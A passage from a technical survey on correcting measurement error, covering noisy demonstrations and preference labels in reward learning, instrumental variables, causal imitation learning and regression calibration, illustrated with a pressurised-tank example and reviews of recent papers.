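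This guarantee requires the expert to be at least locally optimal and the learner to know the dynamics, the expert's objective, the noise bounds, all the other constraints and the general form of the unknown one. Overestimating the noise is usually cautious, but here it makes the inferred rule less safe. If the learner believes that the tank can stray 7 bar from the plan when the true figure is 5, it will assume the expert left too large a margin and put the limit at 62 bar.

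All the experiments were simulations with 100 demonstrations each, in which a point mass, a wheeled robot or one of two quadcopter models had to avoid obstacles. The learned boundaries closely matched the true ones in every simulation. A 2020 method by Chou, Ozay and Berenson, designed for noise-free demonstrations with a fully visible state, got the boundary wrong in the only comparison. The evidence on incomplete readings is limited because the expert lacked part of the state in only one simulation, where it saw the point mass's position but not its velocity. Sensor noise never exceeded 0.02, while disturbances to the motion reached 0.05 in that simulation and more in others.

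### From comparisons to rewards through beliefs

Instead of demonstrating a task, people can compare two recordings and choose the better one. Engineers commonly fit such choices with the Bradley–Terry model, in which

P(first recording preferred) = σ(φ · μ)

where σ is the logistic curve, φ is the difference between the two recordings' total features and μ is the list of reward weights to be learned. If a feature depends on a hidden state, such as the temperature of wax, the learner has to estimate it.

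In *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics*, Zolnouri and Cayci (2026) study how model errors affect reward learning. Their learner fits a POMDP to data, uses it to compute a belief at every step of each recording, and averages the features over that belief. Errors in the POMDP therefore cause errors in the beliefs, then in the features, and finally in the learned weights.

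The first link is delicate because each belief starts from the previous one, so errors can build up. Zolnouri and Cayci prove that they stay bounded on average if

α = (1 − κ_P)(4 − 3κ_Φ) < 1

The number κ_P measures how quickly the system forgets its past. It is the smallest overlap between the next-state probabilities from any two states under the same action, where 1 means identical and 0 means no next state in common. The number κ_Φ is the same measure for the observations. The average belief error is at most 1 / (1 − α) times the error that the wrong model adds at each step, so if α is 0.5, the average belief error is at most twice the error added per step.

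Many physical systems fail this mixing condition. A pan of wax at 30°C and another at 70°C cannot be at the same temperature a second later, so κ_P is 0 and α is at least 1 for any sensor. Beliefs about the wax may still be accurate, but the theorem does not cover this case. The paper acknowledges that the condition can be too conservative for nearly deterministic systems.

The final bound on the error in the reward weights has three parts. Leaving out constants and logarithms, it is

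√d / (ρ√N) + ε / √ζ + √ζ

where N is the number of comparisons, d the number of features and ε the average belief error. The factor ρ gets smaller as recordings get longer, and ζ is a constant that keeps the calculation stable. The first part is ordinary sampling error, the second comes from wrong beliefs and the third is the price of adding ζ. Zolnouri and Cayci set ζ roughly in proportion to ε, so for small errors the last two parts are of order √ε. More comparisons reduce only the first part. Halving the rest requires cutting the belief error to a quarter.

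This is an upper bound, so it does not prove that the remaining error exists. Simulations to check this used between 10 and 50,000 comparisons, with belief errors from 0.05 to 0.30 on a scale where 1 is the maximum. The simulated people judged by the true features, while the learner fitted its weights to the distorted ones. More comparisons improved the weights but did not remove the effect of a fixed belief error. Larger belief errors generally gave worse weights at the same number of comparisons.

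The size of this effect is hard to judge from the main plot because its measure of error includes ζ, which rises with the belief error. The same mistake in the weights can count up to 2.7 times as much at a belief error of 0.30 as at 0.05. When the mistake is measured by ordinary distance, the curves for different belief errors sometimes cross, although larger belief errors still tend to give worse results. The simulation also inserted the belief errors directly, without fitting a POMDP.

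### Comparisons that people get wrong

Zolnouri and Cayci assume that people's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model. In this model, choices are more random when the options are close in value, but real evaluators may also overlook things. *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Kethireddy and Das, 2026) studies labels whose chance of being wrong depends on what the recordings contain. For example, a person may confuse two similar recordings or miss a ball that is barely visible.

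Three simulated walking robots learned with RIME, a method that treats labels as unreliable when they conflict strongly with its current reward model. The training comparisons came from a program that knew the true rewards, but between 10 and 40 per cent of its labels were reversed. With 40 per cent of labels wrong, the average returns were as follows (higher is better).

| Which labels were wrong | Walker | HalfCheetah | Quadruped |
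|---|---|---|---|
| A random selection | 120 | 309 | 102 |
| Mostly those for similar recordings | 360 | 270 | 89 |
| Those the reward model was least sure about | 113 | 2 | 120 |
| A combination of the last two | 170 | 0 | 91 |

Each figure averages only five runs, which often differed widely. At the lowest noise level, structured errors did more harm than random ones in 83 per cent of cases. RIME has trouble with wrong labels on pairs that the reward model is unsure about, because such labels do not conflict strongly with the model's predictions. Three methods with no defence against noise were often as good as RIME or better, and RIME did not come first in 94 per cent of HalfCheetah cases, 63 per cent of Walker cases and 56 per cent of Quadruped cases. Another way to correct wrong labels is to use a small set of trusted ones.

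Some structured errors are fairly harmless. Li and colleagues also used vision-language models to compare pictures of a cart balancing a pole. The smallest model got 46 per cent of comparisons wrong, yet the controller trained on its labels reached a return of −201, compared with −2,237 for one trained on labels with random errors at the same rate. Most of the model's mistakes were on pairs of nearly identical pictures, where a wrong answer hardly changes the learned reward. In a harder football task, even the largest model got 30 per cent wrong, and no controller learned to score reliably.

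### Learned rewards and safety limits

The KKT conditions separate the position of a limit, θ, from its multiplier, p, which measures how quickly the objective would improve if the limit were relaxed. The method of Chiu and colleagues estimates θ, but like most inverse constraint learning, it requires the expert's objective to be known. Learning from comparisons does not require this, but it yields only rewards, so danger is represented as a penalty that other rewards can outweigh.

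An error in the penalty can then lead an agent to accept an action that people would refuse. Suppose people's choices imply a penalty of 10 for an overpressure, but noise in the pressure feature halves the fitted weight to 5. If letting the pressure rise earns 7 units of some other reward, an agent that maximises the learned total will let it rise, although the people who made the comparisons would not. Zolnouri and Cayci bound the error in the weights, but they do not give a false-safe rate, and they leave open what happens when an agent optimises the learned reward.

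The football and walking experiments measured returns, not safety violations. This matters most when people misjudge similar recordings. Confusing two almost identical walks does a robot little harm, but mistaking a pan of wax at 73°C for one at 71°C means passing an unsafe pan as safe. The comparisons that would locate the limit most precisely are therefore among those that people are most likely to get wrong.

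## Second measurements and instruments

Most corrections for measurement error require the engineer to know how large the error is. An engineer who doesn't know this can still recover the true relation between pressure and stretch by installing a second gauge, even one as poor as the first. Economists call this family of methods instrumental variables. *Nonlinear Errors in Variables* (Hausman, Newey and Powell, 1988) describes it as by far the most common remedy for noisy inputs in linear models, and reports that MIT students called the downward bias it removes the "iron law" of econometrics.

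### Two poor gauges

The wall of the imaginary tank stretches by 2 micrometres per bar, so Y = 2X. Two gauges measure the pressure:

W₁ = X + U₁ and W₂ = X + U₂

The pressure and both errors have a variance of 25, and the errors are independent of the pressure and of each other. Ordinary regression of Y on either gauge gives a slope of 1, half the true figure. The instrumental estimator uses both gauges:

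slope = cov(Y, W₂) / cov(W₁, W₂)

In the general linear model, Y = α + βX + ε, the numerator is β·var(X) as long as U₂ is unrelated to X and ε. The denominator is

cov(X + U₁, X + U₂) = var(X) + cov(U₁, U₂) = var(X)

because the two readings move together only when the pressure moves. The ratio is therefore β. For the tank it is 50 / 25 = 2.

Gauge 2 serves here as an instrument. It must be relevant, meaning that it varies with the true state, and valid, meaning that it is unrelated to the error in gauge 1 and to the other causes of the outcome. We can check relevance from the log, because the denominator would be close to zero if the instrument were irrelevant, but we usually cannot check validity that way.

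An instrument does not have to be accurate. If gauge 2 registers only 80 per cent of every change in pressure, the numerator and denominator both shrink by a fifth and the slope is still 2. Gauge 1 must have the right scale, because the same fault there would change the slope to 50 / 20 = 2.5.

An instrument can be something other than a gauge, such as the speed of the pump that fills the tank, provided that the speed affects the wall only through the pressure. If the pump's vibration also stretches the wall, speed is not a valid instrument. *Mismeasured Regressors Without Instruments* (Ben-Moshe, D'Haultfœuille and Lewbel, 2015) shows that such a variable can sometimes still help if its direct effect simply adds to the effect of the true state.

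Averaging the two gauges would be simpler, but it only halves the error variance, which raises the slope to just 1.33. The instrumental estimator removes the bias entirely, but with 1,000 readings its standard error is about 0.09, compared with 0.03 for ordinary regression. The flattened slope is still better for predicting the stretch from a single reading.

### Errors that the gauges share

Two gauges on the same pipe or power supply may make some of the same errors. The covariance of their errors then stays in the denominator:

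slope = β · var(X) / (var(X) + cov(U₁, U₂))

Only the error that the two gauges share attenuates the slope. If half of each gauge's error variance is shared, the slope is 50 / (25 + 12.5) = 1.33. If all of it is shared, the slope is 1, the same as with one gauge.

The engineer may not notice the problem, because swapping the roles of the two gauges gives 1.33 again, so the two estimates agree but are both wrong. A third gauge of a different make, with its own pipe and power supply, would give a slope of 2 when used as the instrument. From the disagreement, the engineer could tell that something is wrong, but not which instrument to distrust. Two inspectors who trained together, or two AI judges built from similar data, can share errors in the same way.

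### Two-stage least squares and weak instruments

With several instruments or several inputs, analysts usually obtain the estimate by two-stage least squares. For the tank it works as follows:

1. Regress gauge 1 on gauge 2. The slope is 25 / 50 = 0.5, so the predicted pressure is 25 + 0.5·W₂.
2. Regress the stretch on the predicted pressure. The slope is 25 / 12.5 = 2.

The prediction is itself a proxy, but its error is of the Berkson type, which does not flatten a straight line.

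An instrument is weak if it is only slightly correlated with the true state. Suppose the engineer uses the outdoor temperature, rescaled to a variance of 1, and its correlation with the pressure is only 0.05. Its covariance with gauge 1 is then 0.25. In a log of 1,000 readings, the sampling error of that covariance has a standard deviation of about 0.22, so the denominator may be close to zero or even negative, and the estimated slope could be very far from the true slope.

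Economists check for this with the first-stage F statistic, which for one instrument is the squared ratio of the first-stage slope to its standard error. A common rule of thumb is that F should be at least 10. It would typically be about 2 for outdoor temperature and more than 300 for gauge 2.

A weak instrument also magnifies small violations of validity. If warm weather slightly stretches the wall by itself and adds 0.1 to the numerator, the estimate becomes (0.5 + 0.1) / 0.25 = 2.4, and a longer log doesn't correct it. The same flaw in gauge 2, rescaled in the same way, would give 2.03.

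### Curved and yes/no rules

Two-stage least squares is in general inconsistent when the relation is curved, meaning it converges to the wrong answer as the data grow. Hausman and colleagues explain that replacing the true value with a noisy reading inside a curved function g produces an error of roughly the reading's error times the slope of g at that point. The slope depends on the reading, so the error no longer separates from the input, and an instrument related to the input is usually related to the error too.

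A cubic relation shows what goes wrong. Measure pressure from its average, rescale it to a variance of 1, give each gauge an error variance of 1 and let the outcome be Y = X³. The first stage gives a prediction P, and X = P + V, where the scatter V has a variance of 0.5. At a given P, the outcome averages

P³ + 3 · 0.5 · P = P³ + 1.5P

The second stage therefore fits a linear term that the true curve does not have, so the fitted curve rises near the average pressure, where the true curve is flat.

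*Identification and estimation of polynomial errors-in-variables models* (Hausman, Newey and colleagues, 1991) gives a solution for polynomials, also set out in the 1988 paper, that adds a regression of the product W₁·Y on powers of P. In the cubic example, that product averages P⁴ + 3P² + 0.75. If the true curve were bX + X³ and the scatter had variance v, the coefficient on P in the regression of Y would be b + 3v, and the coefficient on P² in the regression of W₁·Y would be b + 6v. The observed values are 1.5 and 3, so v is 0.5 and b is 0, which is correct.

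The solution requires the scatter V to be independent of the instrument, with the same spread and shape at every prediction, whereas the linear case only requires V to be uncorrelated with the instrument. In a variant that uses the second gauge directly, without a first-stage prediction, that gauge's error must be independent of the true pressure, so a gauge that becomes less precise at high pressure would not qualify. With instruments, the method produces two extra equations, which the analyst can use to partly test the assumptions.

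Schennach (2007), in the supplement to *Instrumental Variable Estimation of Nonlinear Errors-in-Variables Models*, extends the approach to curves that are not polynomials. It uses the same two averages, of Y and of W₁·Y at each prediction. Scatter blurs both of them, and a Fourier transform, which rewrites a curve as a sum of waves, turns that blurring into multiplication:

transform of average Y = γ · φ

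transform of average W₁·Y = γ′ · φ (apart from a constant factor)

Here γ is the transform of the true curve, γ′ is its derivative and φ depends only on the scatter. Dividing one equation by the other cancels φ, so the analyst can find the curve without knowing how the scatter is distributed. The analyst must specify the form of the curve up to a few unknown numbers, and the curve cannot grow faster than some power of X. To avoid dividing by something close to zero, the estimator also discards cases in ranges where predictions are sparse, which is usually where the dangerous pressures in a safety log lie.

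For a yes/no rule, the scatter around the predicted pressure shrinks a probit coefficient b by the Berkson factor, 1 / √(1 + b²s²), where the variance s² is 12.5 for the tank. If the scatter is normal, the engineer can reverse this:

b = b′ / √(1 − b′²s²)

where b′ is the fitted coefficient. The two gauges even supply s², because their covariance gives the variance of the pressure and the first stage gives the variance of the predictions.

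But when the limit is steep, small errors in s² change the corrected coefficient a lot, so two noisy gauges may reveal a steep limit without giving a reliable estimate of its steepness. Suppose b is 1 per bar, so that the risk climbs from 16 to 84 per cent within 2 bar, and the fitted coefficient is 0.272. If the engineer underestimates s² by 5 per cent, the corrected coefficient is 0.78. Overestimating it by 5 per cent gives 1.63, and if the overestimate exceeds 8 per cent, the formula has no solution.

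### Earlier readings as instruments

If a plant has only one gauge, an earlier reading can serve as the instrument. Pressure changes slowly, so the earlier reading is correlated with the current pressure, and it is a valid instrument if the gauge's errors are independent from one reading to the next.

Gauge errors often persist, however. Suppose that pressures one reading apart have a correlation of 0.9, that errors one reading apart have a correlation of r, and that both correlations fade by the same factor with each further reading. Using the reading from k steps earlier, the tank's estimated slope is

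2 · 0.9ᵏ / (0.9ᵏ + rᵏ)

| Age of the instrument (readings) | Slope if errors fade quickly (r = 0.5) | Slope if errors fade slowly (r = 0.95) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.29 | 0.97 |
| 2 | 1.53 | 0.95 |
| 5 | 1.90 | 0.87 |
| 10 | 1.99 | 0.74 |

The true slope is 2 and ordinary regression gives 1. When the error fades faster than the pressure changes, an older reading gives a less biased estimate, though it is a weaker instrument. When the error lasts longer than the changes in pressure, as in a gauge that drifts over weeks, using any earlier reading as the instrument gives a worse estimate than ordinary regression, and older readings give the worst estimates. A constant offset still doesn't bias the slope.

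### Imitating a pilot in the wind

Lagged instruments also help machines that learn by copying an expert. The simplest form of imitation, behavioural cloning, fits a rule that predicts the expert's action from the current state. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Imitation Learning under Temporally Correlated Noise*, study recordings in which something other than the expert's intention also affected the actions. In their example, a pilot tries to fly a small helicopter straight in a persistent wind. The recorded action at time t is

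aₜ = π(sₜ) + uₜ + uₜ₋₁

where π is the pilot's rule, sₜ is the state and each u is a gust that affects two actions in a row. The gust uₜ₋₁ has already pushed the craft to the left, and it is still turning it left. A cloned rule learns that being on the left is a reason to turn further left, and more recordings don't correct this.

The previous state, sₜ₋₁, is a valid instrument because it predates the gust that affects both sₜ and aₜ. Swamy and colleagues use it in two algorithms.

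DoubIL needs a simulator. It first clones the expert in the ordinary, biased way and simulates a new current state from each recorded earlier state. It then fits a rule that predicts the recorded actions from the simulated states. The simulated states are affected by new gusts, unrelated to the ones that affected the recorded actions.

ResiduIL needs only the recordings and sets up a game between two functions. The function π proposes a rule, and its opponent f tries to predict the rule's errors from the earlier state. They compete over

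average of 2(aₜ − π(sₜ))·f(sₜ₋₁) − f(sₜ₋₁)²

which π tries to make small and f tries to make large. If f can find no pattern, the rule's errors average zero at every earlier state, which is the condition that the instrument imposes.

The paper proves that the learner's total reward falls short of the expert's by at most c·κ·ε·T². Here T is the number of steps, ε is the part of the rule's error that the earlier state reveals, and c depends on the noise (½ for standard normal noise). The factor κ is the largest possible ratio between the full error and the revealed part, so it is 1 for a perfect instrument and larger for a weak one. With 100 steps, where total reward ranges from −100 to 100, an ε of 0.01 and a κ of 1 give a bound of 50. A κ of 5 raises the bound to 250, which is uninformative because the gap can't exceed 200.

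Swamy and colleagues tested both algorithms on a simulated moon lander and two simulated walking robots. Both algorithms matched the expert's intended actions more closely than cloning did. On the walking robots, they nearly matched the expert's performance once they had enough data. The difference between the cloned rule and the corrected one at any state equals the average disturbance there, so comparing the two rules also provides a check for hidden disturbances. In every test the learner saw each state exactly, so the results concern noise in recorded actions, not in sensors.

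### Disturbances of unknown length

If a gust affects more than two actions, the state one step earlier already contains its effect and is no longer a valid instrument. In *Confounded Causal Imitation Learning with Instrumental Variables*, Zeng, Nie and colleagues (2025) found that DoubIL and ResiduIL did much worse when each disturbance affected three actions in a row. An older state would be valid, but someone has to know how far back to go. Going back too far is also a problem, as Swamy and colleagues showed in a simulation of a brick sliding on ice, where κ grew with the length of the disturbance.

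Zeng and colleagues propose a test for choosing the instrument. For each candidate past state, their program fits a rule whose errors average zero given that state, then checks whether the errors are fully independent of the state, including in their spread and shape. A valid instrument passes because only unrelated noise remains in the errors, while an invalid one usually leaves errors that still depend on the state, such as by varying more at some states than at others. The program starts with the most recent state and stops at the first that passes.

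The test cannot work if every relation is linear and all the noise is normal, because uncorrelated variables are then also independent, so every candidate passes. The stopping rule can also fail when the data set is small, because there may be too little evidence to reject an invalid state, and the program then selects one that is too recent.

The program eventually chose a valid state more than 80 per cent of the time in the same three kinds of simulation, with disturbances lasting three to seven steps and seven shapes of noise. The rules learned with the chosen states also beat cloning, DoubIL and ResiduIL. Zeng and colleagues expect the method to do worse if the pattern of disturbance changes over time.

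### When the reward is the faulty reading

An agent that learns by trial and error faces an additional problem because its own decisions determine what data it collects next. Li, Luo and colleagues (2021), in *Asymptotic Theory for IV-Based Reinforcement Learning with Potential Endogeneity*, illustrate this with a delivery company that sets bonuses for its riders. Larger bonuses lead riders to press customers for good ratings, so the recorded reward overstates the true one, and the gap widens as bonuses grow.

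In Li and colleagues' model, the true effectiveness of bonuses could be 0.25, and the company's estimate could be 0.25 plus half the effectiveness its current policy assumes. If the company starts from the correct value, it estimates 0.375 from its data. It then raises bonuses and estimates 0.4375 from the new data. The estimates converge to 0.5, twice the true value. Li and colleagues call the additional error reinforcement bias.

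They correct it within Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the long-run value of each action in each state. At each step, ordinary Q-learning compares its earlier estimate with the recorded reward plus the estimated value of the next state. It then adjusts the weight on each feature in proportion to the difference multiplied by the feature's value. For this adjustment, the instrumental version uses the feature's value as predicted from an instrument, as in two-stage least squares. The instrument must be unrelated to the error in the reward, and it must affect the next state only through the current state and action. Earlier states and actions can qualify, but older ones are weaker instruments, and using many at once can bring the bias back.

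The simulations used a stronger instrument than a lag. The program generated each action as the sum of two random parts, one that affected the error in the reward and one that served as the instrument. When the agent gave moderate weight to future rewards, the method's 95 per cent confidence intervals contained the best action in 94 to 99 per cent of runs. Even with this instrument, the share fell to between 65 and 74 per cent when future rewards counted for more and the data came from a policy far from the best one. A variant that improved its policy while collecting data stayed close to 95 per cent.

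### Two proxies for a hidden condition

Sometimes every available variable is related to the hidden condition, so none is a valid instrument. *Causal Imitation Learning Under Measurement Error and Distribution Shift* (Bo and Ghassami, 2026) shows that two imperfect proxies can be enough even without an instrument. Its method, CausIL, builds on a branch of statistics called proximal causal inference.

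In one example, a driver reacts to the car's current state S and to the road's grip U, which the driver sensed a moment earlier. The recordings omit U but include S, the car's previous state Z, and a noisy measurement W, such as a wheel-slip signal. CausIL uses W and Z as its two proxies. Once S and the road's grip are known, Z must give no further information about the driver's action. W must depend only on the road, so a slip sensor that reads higher at higher speeds would break the method.

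CausIL estimates what the driver would do if someone placed the car in state S regardless of the road. For discrete data, the formula is

P(action if placed in s) = P(A | Z, s) · P(W | Z, s)⁻¹ · P(W)

Each term on the right is a table of frequencies from the recordings, and the exponent −1 denotes a matrix inverse.

In a hypothetical example, a car approaches a bend at a certain speed, and the driver brakes only if the road is icy. A moment earlier, the car was either slowing down or holding its speed.

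| Recorded moments | Sensor shows "slip" | Driver brakes |
|---|---|---|
| At the bend, car had been slowing | 56% | 60% |
| At the bend, car had held its speed | 26% | 10% |
| All driving | 32% | (not needed) |

In matrix form, with "brake" and "slip" in the top rows, the calculation is

[0.6 0.1; 0.4 0.9] · [0.56 0.26; 0.44 0.74]⁻¹ · [0.32; 0.68] = [0.2; 0.8]

where semicolons separate rows. The inverse finds the mixture of the two groups whose sensor readings match those of all driving. That mixture is 20 per cent "slowing" and 80 per cent "held its speed", since 0.2 × 56 + 0.8 × 26 = 32. Applying it to the driver's actions gives 0.2 × 60 + 0.8 × 10 = 20 per cent braking. This is correct, because the example assumes that 20 per cent of all driving is on ice. The calculation uses neither that figure nor the sensor's accuracy, which is 80 per cent on both kinds of road.

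If the hidden condition has k possible values, the inverse exists only when both proxies have at least k values and the matrix P(W | Z, s) has rank k at every current state. In the example, the two "slip" percentages must differ. A sensor that does not respond to ice would give the same percentage in both rows, and no calculation could recover the driver's behaviour.

A small difference between the percentages also makes the estimated mixture sensitive to error, much as a weak instrument would. The percentages here differ by 30 points, so a 1-point error in the figure for all driving shifts the estimate by about 3 points. If they differed by only 2 points, the same error would shift it by 50 points.

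### Bridge functions for continuous readings

When the readings are continuous, a function h replaces the matrix inverse. Bo and Ghassami call it a confounding bridge. For each action a, it must satisfy

average of hₐ(W, s) given Z and s = P(A = a | Z, s)

for every previous state Z. The average of hₐ(W, s) over all measurements in the data is then the probability that the expert would take action a if placed in state s.

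In the driving example, the bridge for braking is 4/3 when the sensor shows "slip" and −1/3 when it shows "grip". Averaged over many readings, these values correct for the sensor's errors. The average is 0.8 × 4/3 − 0.2 × 1/3 = 1 on ice and 0.2 × 4/3 − 0.8 × 1/3 = 0 on a dry road, which matches what the driver does. Over all driving it is 0.2, as before. The values are not probabilities, and they can't be used to decide whether to brake at a single reading.

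The rank condition becomes a completeness condition, which requires the previous state to vary enough to reveal any pattern in the hidden condition. CausIL finds h through a game much like the one in ResiduIL and penalises complicated functions, because small errors in the data could otherwise cause large errors in h.

### Simulated drivers and simulated clinicians

Bo and Ghassami compared CausIL with two kinds of cloning, one that uses only the current state and one that also uses the measurement and the previous state. In their simulation, the hidden condition, state, measurement and action each had four possible values. Cloning without the measurement got worse when they changed how states depend on the hidden condition, while cloning with the measurement got worse when they changed the sensor. CausIL's error stayed nearly the same in both cases.

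CausIL uses the measurement in training, but the finished rule takes only the current state as input, so a changed or faulty sensor cannot affect it after training.

The other test used hourly records of intensive-care patients. The vital signs were real, and so was the hidden condition, blood lactate, except where missing measurements were interpolated. The records did not include treatments, so a formula simulated the clinician's choice among three levels of circulatory support. The noisy lactate measurement was also simulated. The test therefore shows that CausIL can recover a known formula from realistic patient data, but it does not show that CausIL can imitate doctors.

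CausIL had lower errors than cloning when the researchers reversed the relation between lactate and its measurement. It also did better when tested only on patients who had spent at least 12 hours in intensive care and whose lactate was in the top tenth. The paper's theory does not explain this second result, because it guarantees stability only if the hidden condition stays about as common as before, and selecting patients with high lactate changes how common it is.

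### The cost of averaging over the hidden condition

CausIL learns a rule that picks the action the expert would take most often across all hidden conditions, weighted by how common each condition is in the whole population. At the bend, the driver would brake 20 per cent of the time, so the rule never brakes.

Bo and Ghassami acknowledge that measurements usually help when nothing changes between training and use. The example shows how much they can help. Suppose the car had been slowing in 90 per cent of the recorded moments at the bend. The road is then icy in 55 per cent of those moments, because drivers tend to reach that speed there when conditions are bad.

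| Rule | Matches the driver | Icy moments without braking | Matches the driver if the sensor's readings reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning from the current state (always brakes) | 55% | 0% | 55% |
| Cloning with the sensor and previous state | 81% | 21% | 27% |
| CausIL (never brakes) | 45% | 100% | 45% |

CausIL does better under a different kind of change. If the car moves to a region where its speed at the bend is unrelated to ice, and 20 per cent of roads are still icy, CausIL matches the driver 80 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for the rule that always brakes. However, CausIL does not brake on any of the icy roads.

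This is a serious drawback for safety, because dangerous conditions tend to be rare. A condition present 5 per cent of the time can never change the most common action on its own, however disastrous that action is when the condition occurs. An engineer could instead apply a cost-based threshold, so that the car brakes whenever the estimated probability of the expert braking is at least 1 per cent. The car would then brake at every such bend, icy or dry, because the rule uses only the current state, which is the same in both cases.

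## Checking a subsample against the truth

Instruments and second proxies let an engineer correct for measurement error without ever observing the true state. The correction is simpler if someone can occasionally observe that state. For example, a plant could use its poor gauge all year and pay an inspector to measure the pressure with a laboratory gauge on 100 occasions. Those 100 occasions form a validation subsample, for which the engineer has both the reading W and the true state X. Lotspeich and Manschot (2025), in *Two-phase validation sampling via principal components to improve efficiency in multi-model estimation*, describe the medical version, in which researchers collect cheap data on every patient and then have experts review the charts of a few.

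### Regression calibration

Researchers usually use such checks for regression calibration, which was the most common correction among the 126 studies of diet that Bennett, Landry and colleagues (2017) reviewed in *Systematic review of statistical approaches to quantify, or correct for, measurement error*.

Take the tank whose wall stretches by 2 micrometres per bar, with a log of 1,000 gauge readings and the stretch at each. Suppose the inspector made the 100 checks at random moments before the plant installed its strain sensor, so no record contains both the true pressure and the stretch. The engineer then proceeds as follows:

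1. Fit a line that predicts X from W in the subsample. It comes out close to X̂ = 25 + 0.5W, where the slope is the reliability ratio λ.
2. Replace every reading in the log with its predicted pressure, so that 60 becomes 55.
3. Regress the stretch on the predicted pressures. The slope is now 2 instead of 1, as it was with two-stage least squares.
4. Widen the margin of error to allow for the uncertainty in the first line. With 100 checks, its slope has a standard error of about 0.05, or 10 per cent of its value, so the corrected slope has a standard error of about 0.21. A program that treats the predicted pressures as exact would report 0.06.

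*Methods to account for uncertainties in exposure assessment* counts the last step, which people easily forget, as part of the method. The software package *mecor* (2021) does this step with either a formula or the bootstrap, which repeats the procedure on many resampled versions of the data.

Predictions from the old gauge stay the same after the correction. The original line predicts a stretch of 50 + W micrometres, and the corrected one predicts 2 × (25 + 0.5W), which is equal. At a reading of 60, both give 110. But the engineer now has a rule stated in true pressure, which still holds when the sensor changes. If the plant buys a perfect gauge and it shows 60, the corrected rule predicts 120 micrometres, which is right, while the old line predicts 110. If the new gauge has some error, the engineer only has to redo the first line, 25 + 0.5W, which converts a reading to true pressure.

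Regression calibration is less dependable for yes/no outcomes, because the true pressures still scatter around the predicted ones and this flattens a steep curve. For logistic models, Li, Spiegelman and colleagues (2026), in *Transportability of Regression Calibration with External Validation Studies for Measurement Error Correction*, use the rule of thumb that the squared coefficient times the variance of that scatter should be below 0.5. The tank's scatter has a variance of 12.5, so the coefficient must be below 0.2 per bar, and the odds of failure can rise by no more than about 22 per cent with each bar. The odds rise much faster than that near a steep physical limit, such as a seal's.

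### Checks from another plant

A subsample is internal if it comes from the same log as the readings to be corrected, and external if it comes from elsewhere. Using an external subsample saves the expense of new checks, but it may give the wrong correction even if it comes from a plant with the same gauge. The line that predicts X from W depends on how much the pressure varies as well as on the gauge, and that variation may differ between plants.

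Suppose the checks come from a well-run plant where the pressure has a standard deviation of 2 bar instead of 5. The reliability ratio there is 0.14, so the engineer divides the flattened slope of 1 by 0.14 and gets about 7.2 micrometres per bar. The true slope is 2, so the correction makes the estimate worse.

Li and colleagues show that borrowed checks are safe if the gauge behaves the same way in both places and the true states have the same variance, after allowing for any other recorded features. The averages and the shapes of the distributions may differ. In simulations, the correction remained accurate when the true values in the external study had a lopsided distribution with the right variance. When the variances differ, the corrected estimate is biased, but usually less than the uncorrected one. For the tank, correction makes the estimate worse only if the other plant's standard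 deviation is below about 3.5 bar.

*Improving Transportability of Regression Calibration Under the Main/External Validation Study Design* (Li, Spiegelman and colleagues, 2025) gives a correction for linear models. It takes only the instrument's properties from the external study and the rest from the main study. For the tank, the variance of the gauge's error (25) comes from the other plant, and the variance of the readings (50) comes from the home log. The calibration slope is then 1 − 25/50 = 0.5, the correct value.

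The inspector's instrument may also be imperfect, and statisticians call such an instrument an alloyed gold standard. Its random error does little damage because it affects the outcome of the first regression and averages out. Error that it shares with the gauge does not average out and makes the corrected slope too low, as when two gauges share errors.

### Simulation-extrapolation

Sometimes an engineer knows the size of the gauge's error but has no true pressures. The error estimate may come from the manufacturer, or from pairs of readings taken at the same moment, since half the variance of the differences within pairs is the error variance. Such pairs show only random error, and Bennett and colleagues point out that finding a systematic error requires a different instrument.

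Simulation-extrapolation, or SIMEX, requires only the error variance. A program adds more random noise to the readings, refits the model and records how much worse the estimate gets. Nab and Groenwold describe the usual settings, which add noise with 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2 times the original error variance and average 100 repetitions at each level. For the tank, the slope falls from 1 to 0.80, 0.67, 0.57 and 0.50. The program then fits a curve through these five values and extends it back to the point where the total error would be zero.

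The answer depends on the curve. The tank's slopes follow 2 / (2 + s), where s is the added noise as a multiple of the original error variance, and at s = −1 this gives the true slope of 2. An analyst with a more complicated model will not know the formula and will normally use a quadratic, which gives 1.49 here and removes only about half of the bias in the uncorrected slope of 1.

Nab and Groenwold found the same tendency. In their blood-pressure example, SIMEX raised the estimate only to 1.67, while regression calibration raised it to 2.04. In simulations of linear and logistic models, the median bias was −19 per cent for SIMEX and 0.8 per cent for regression calibration. SIMEX's 95 per cent confidence intervals typically contained the true value only 85 per cent of the time. They recommend regression calibration when only the error variance is available.

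### What differential error breaks

All these corrections assume that, once the true state is known, a reading gives no further information about the outcome. Suppose instead that the gauge's errors come entirely from the weather, and that heat also stretches the wall by one extra micrometre for each bar of error. The uncorrected slope is then 1.5, which is 25 per cent too low. Regression calibration doubles it to 3, which is 50 per cent too high.

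If the strain sensor is running during the inspector's checks, the engineer can ignore the gauge and regress the stretch on the true pressure in the subsample. This gives a slope of 2 if the inspector chose the moments at random. If the inspector came only when the gauge was about 14 bar above or below its average, the slope would be 2.6. Extreme readings tend to occur when the pressure and the weather push the gauge in the same direction, so at those moments hot weather accompanies high pressure, and the wall's response to heat looks like a response to pressure.

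Nab, van Smeden and colleagues (2021), in *Sampling Strategies for Internal Validation Samples for Exposure Measurement–Error Correction*, encountered this problem in real data. They wanted to know how insulin resistance depends on visceral fat (the fat around the organs), which takes an MRI scan to measure. Waist circumference is a cheap proxy. In 648 Dutch people with both measurements, insulin resistance was 27 per cent higher for each standard deviation of visceral fat, and 30 per cent higher for each standard deviation of waist circumference.

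The researchers then pretended that only 260 people had been scanned. They chose the 260 at random, in equal numbers from ten bands of waist size, or from the two ends of the waist range. They repeated each method in 500 resampled data sets. The correct answer is 27 per cent.

| Analysis | Random | Ten bands | Two ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scanned people only | 26% | 20% | 18% |
| Regression calibration for everyone | 67% | 60% | 59% |
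| Regression calibration, with the scan where there is one | 32% | 25% | 22% |

Only the analysis of randomly chosen scans came close for a good reason. The other figures near 27 per cent average an estimate that is too low with one that is far too high. Nab and colleagues suspect that waist size also reflects fat under the skin, which has its own link to insulin resistance. When they simulated data with this kind of error, the uncorrected estimate was off by 25 per cent and standard regression calibration by about 75 per cent, whichever people they scanned.

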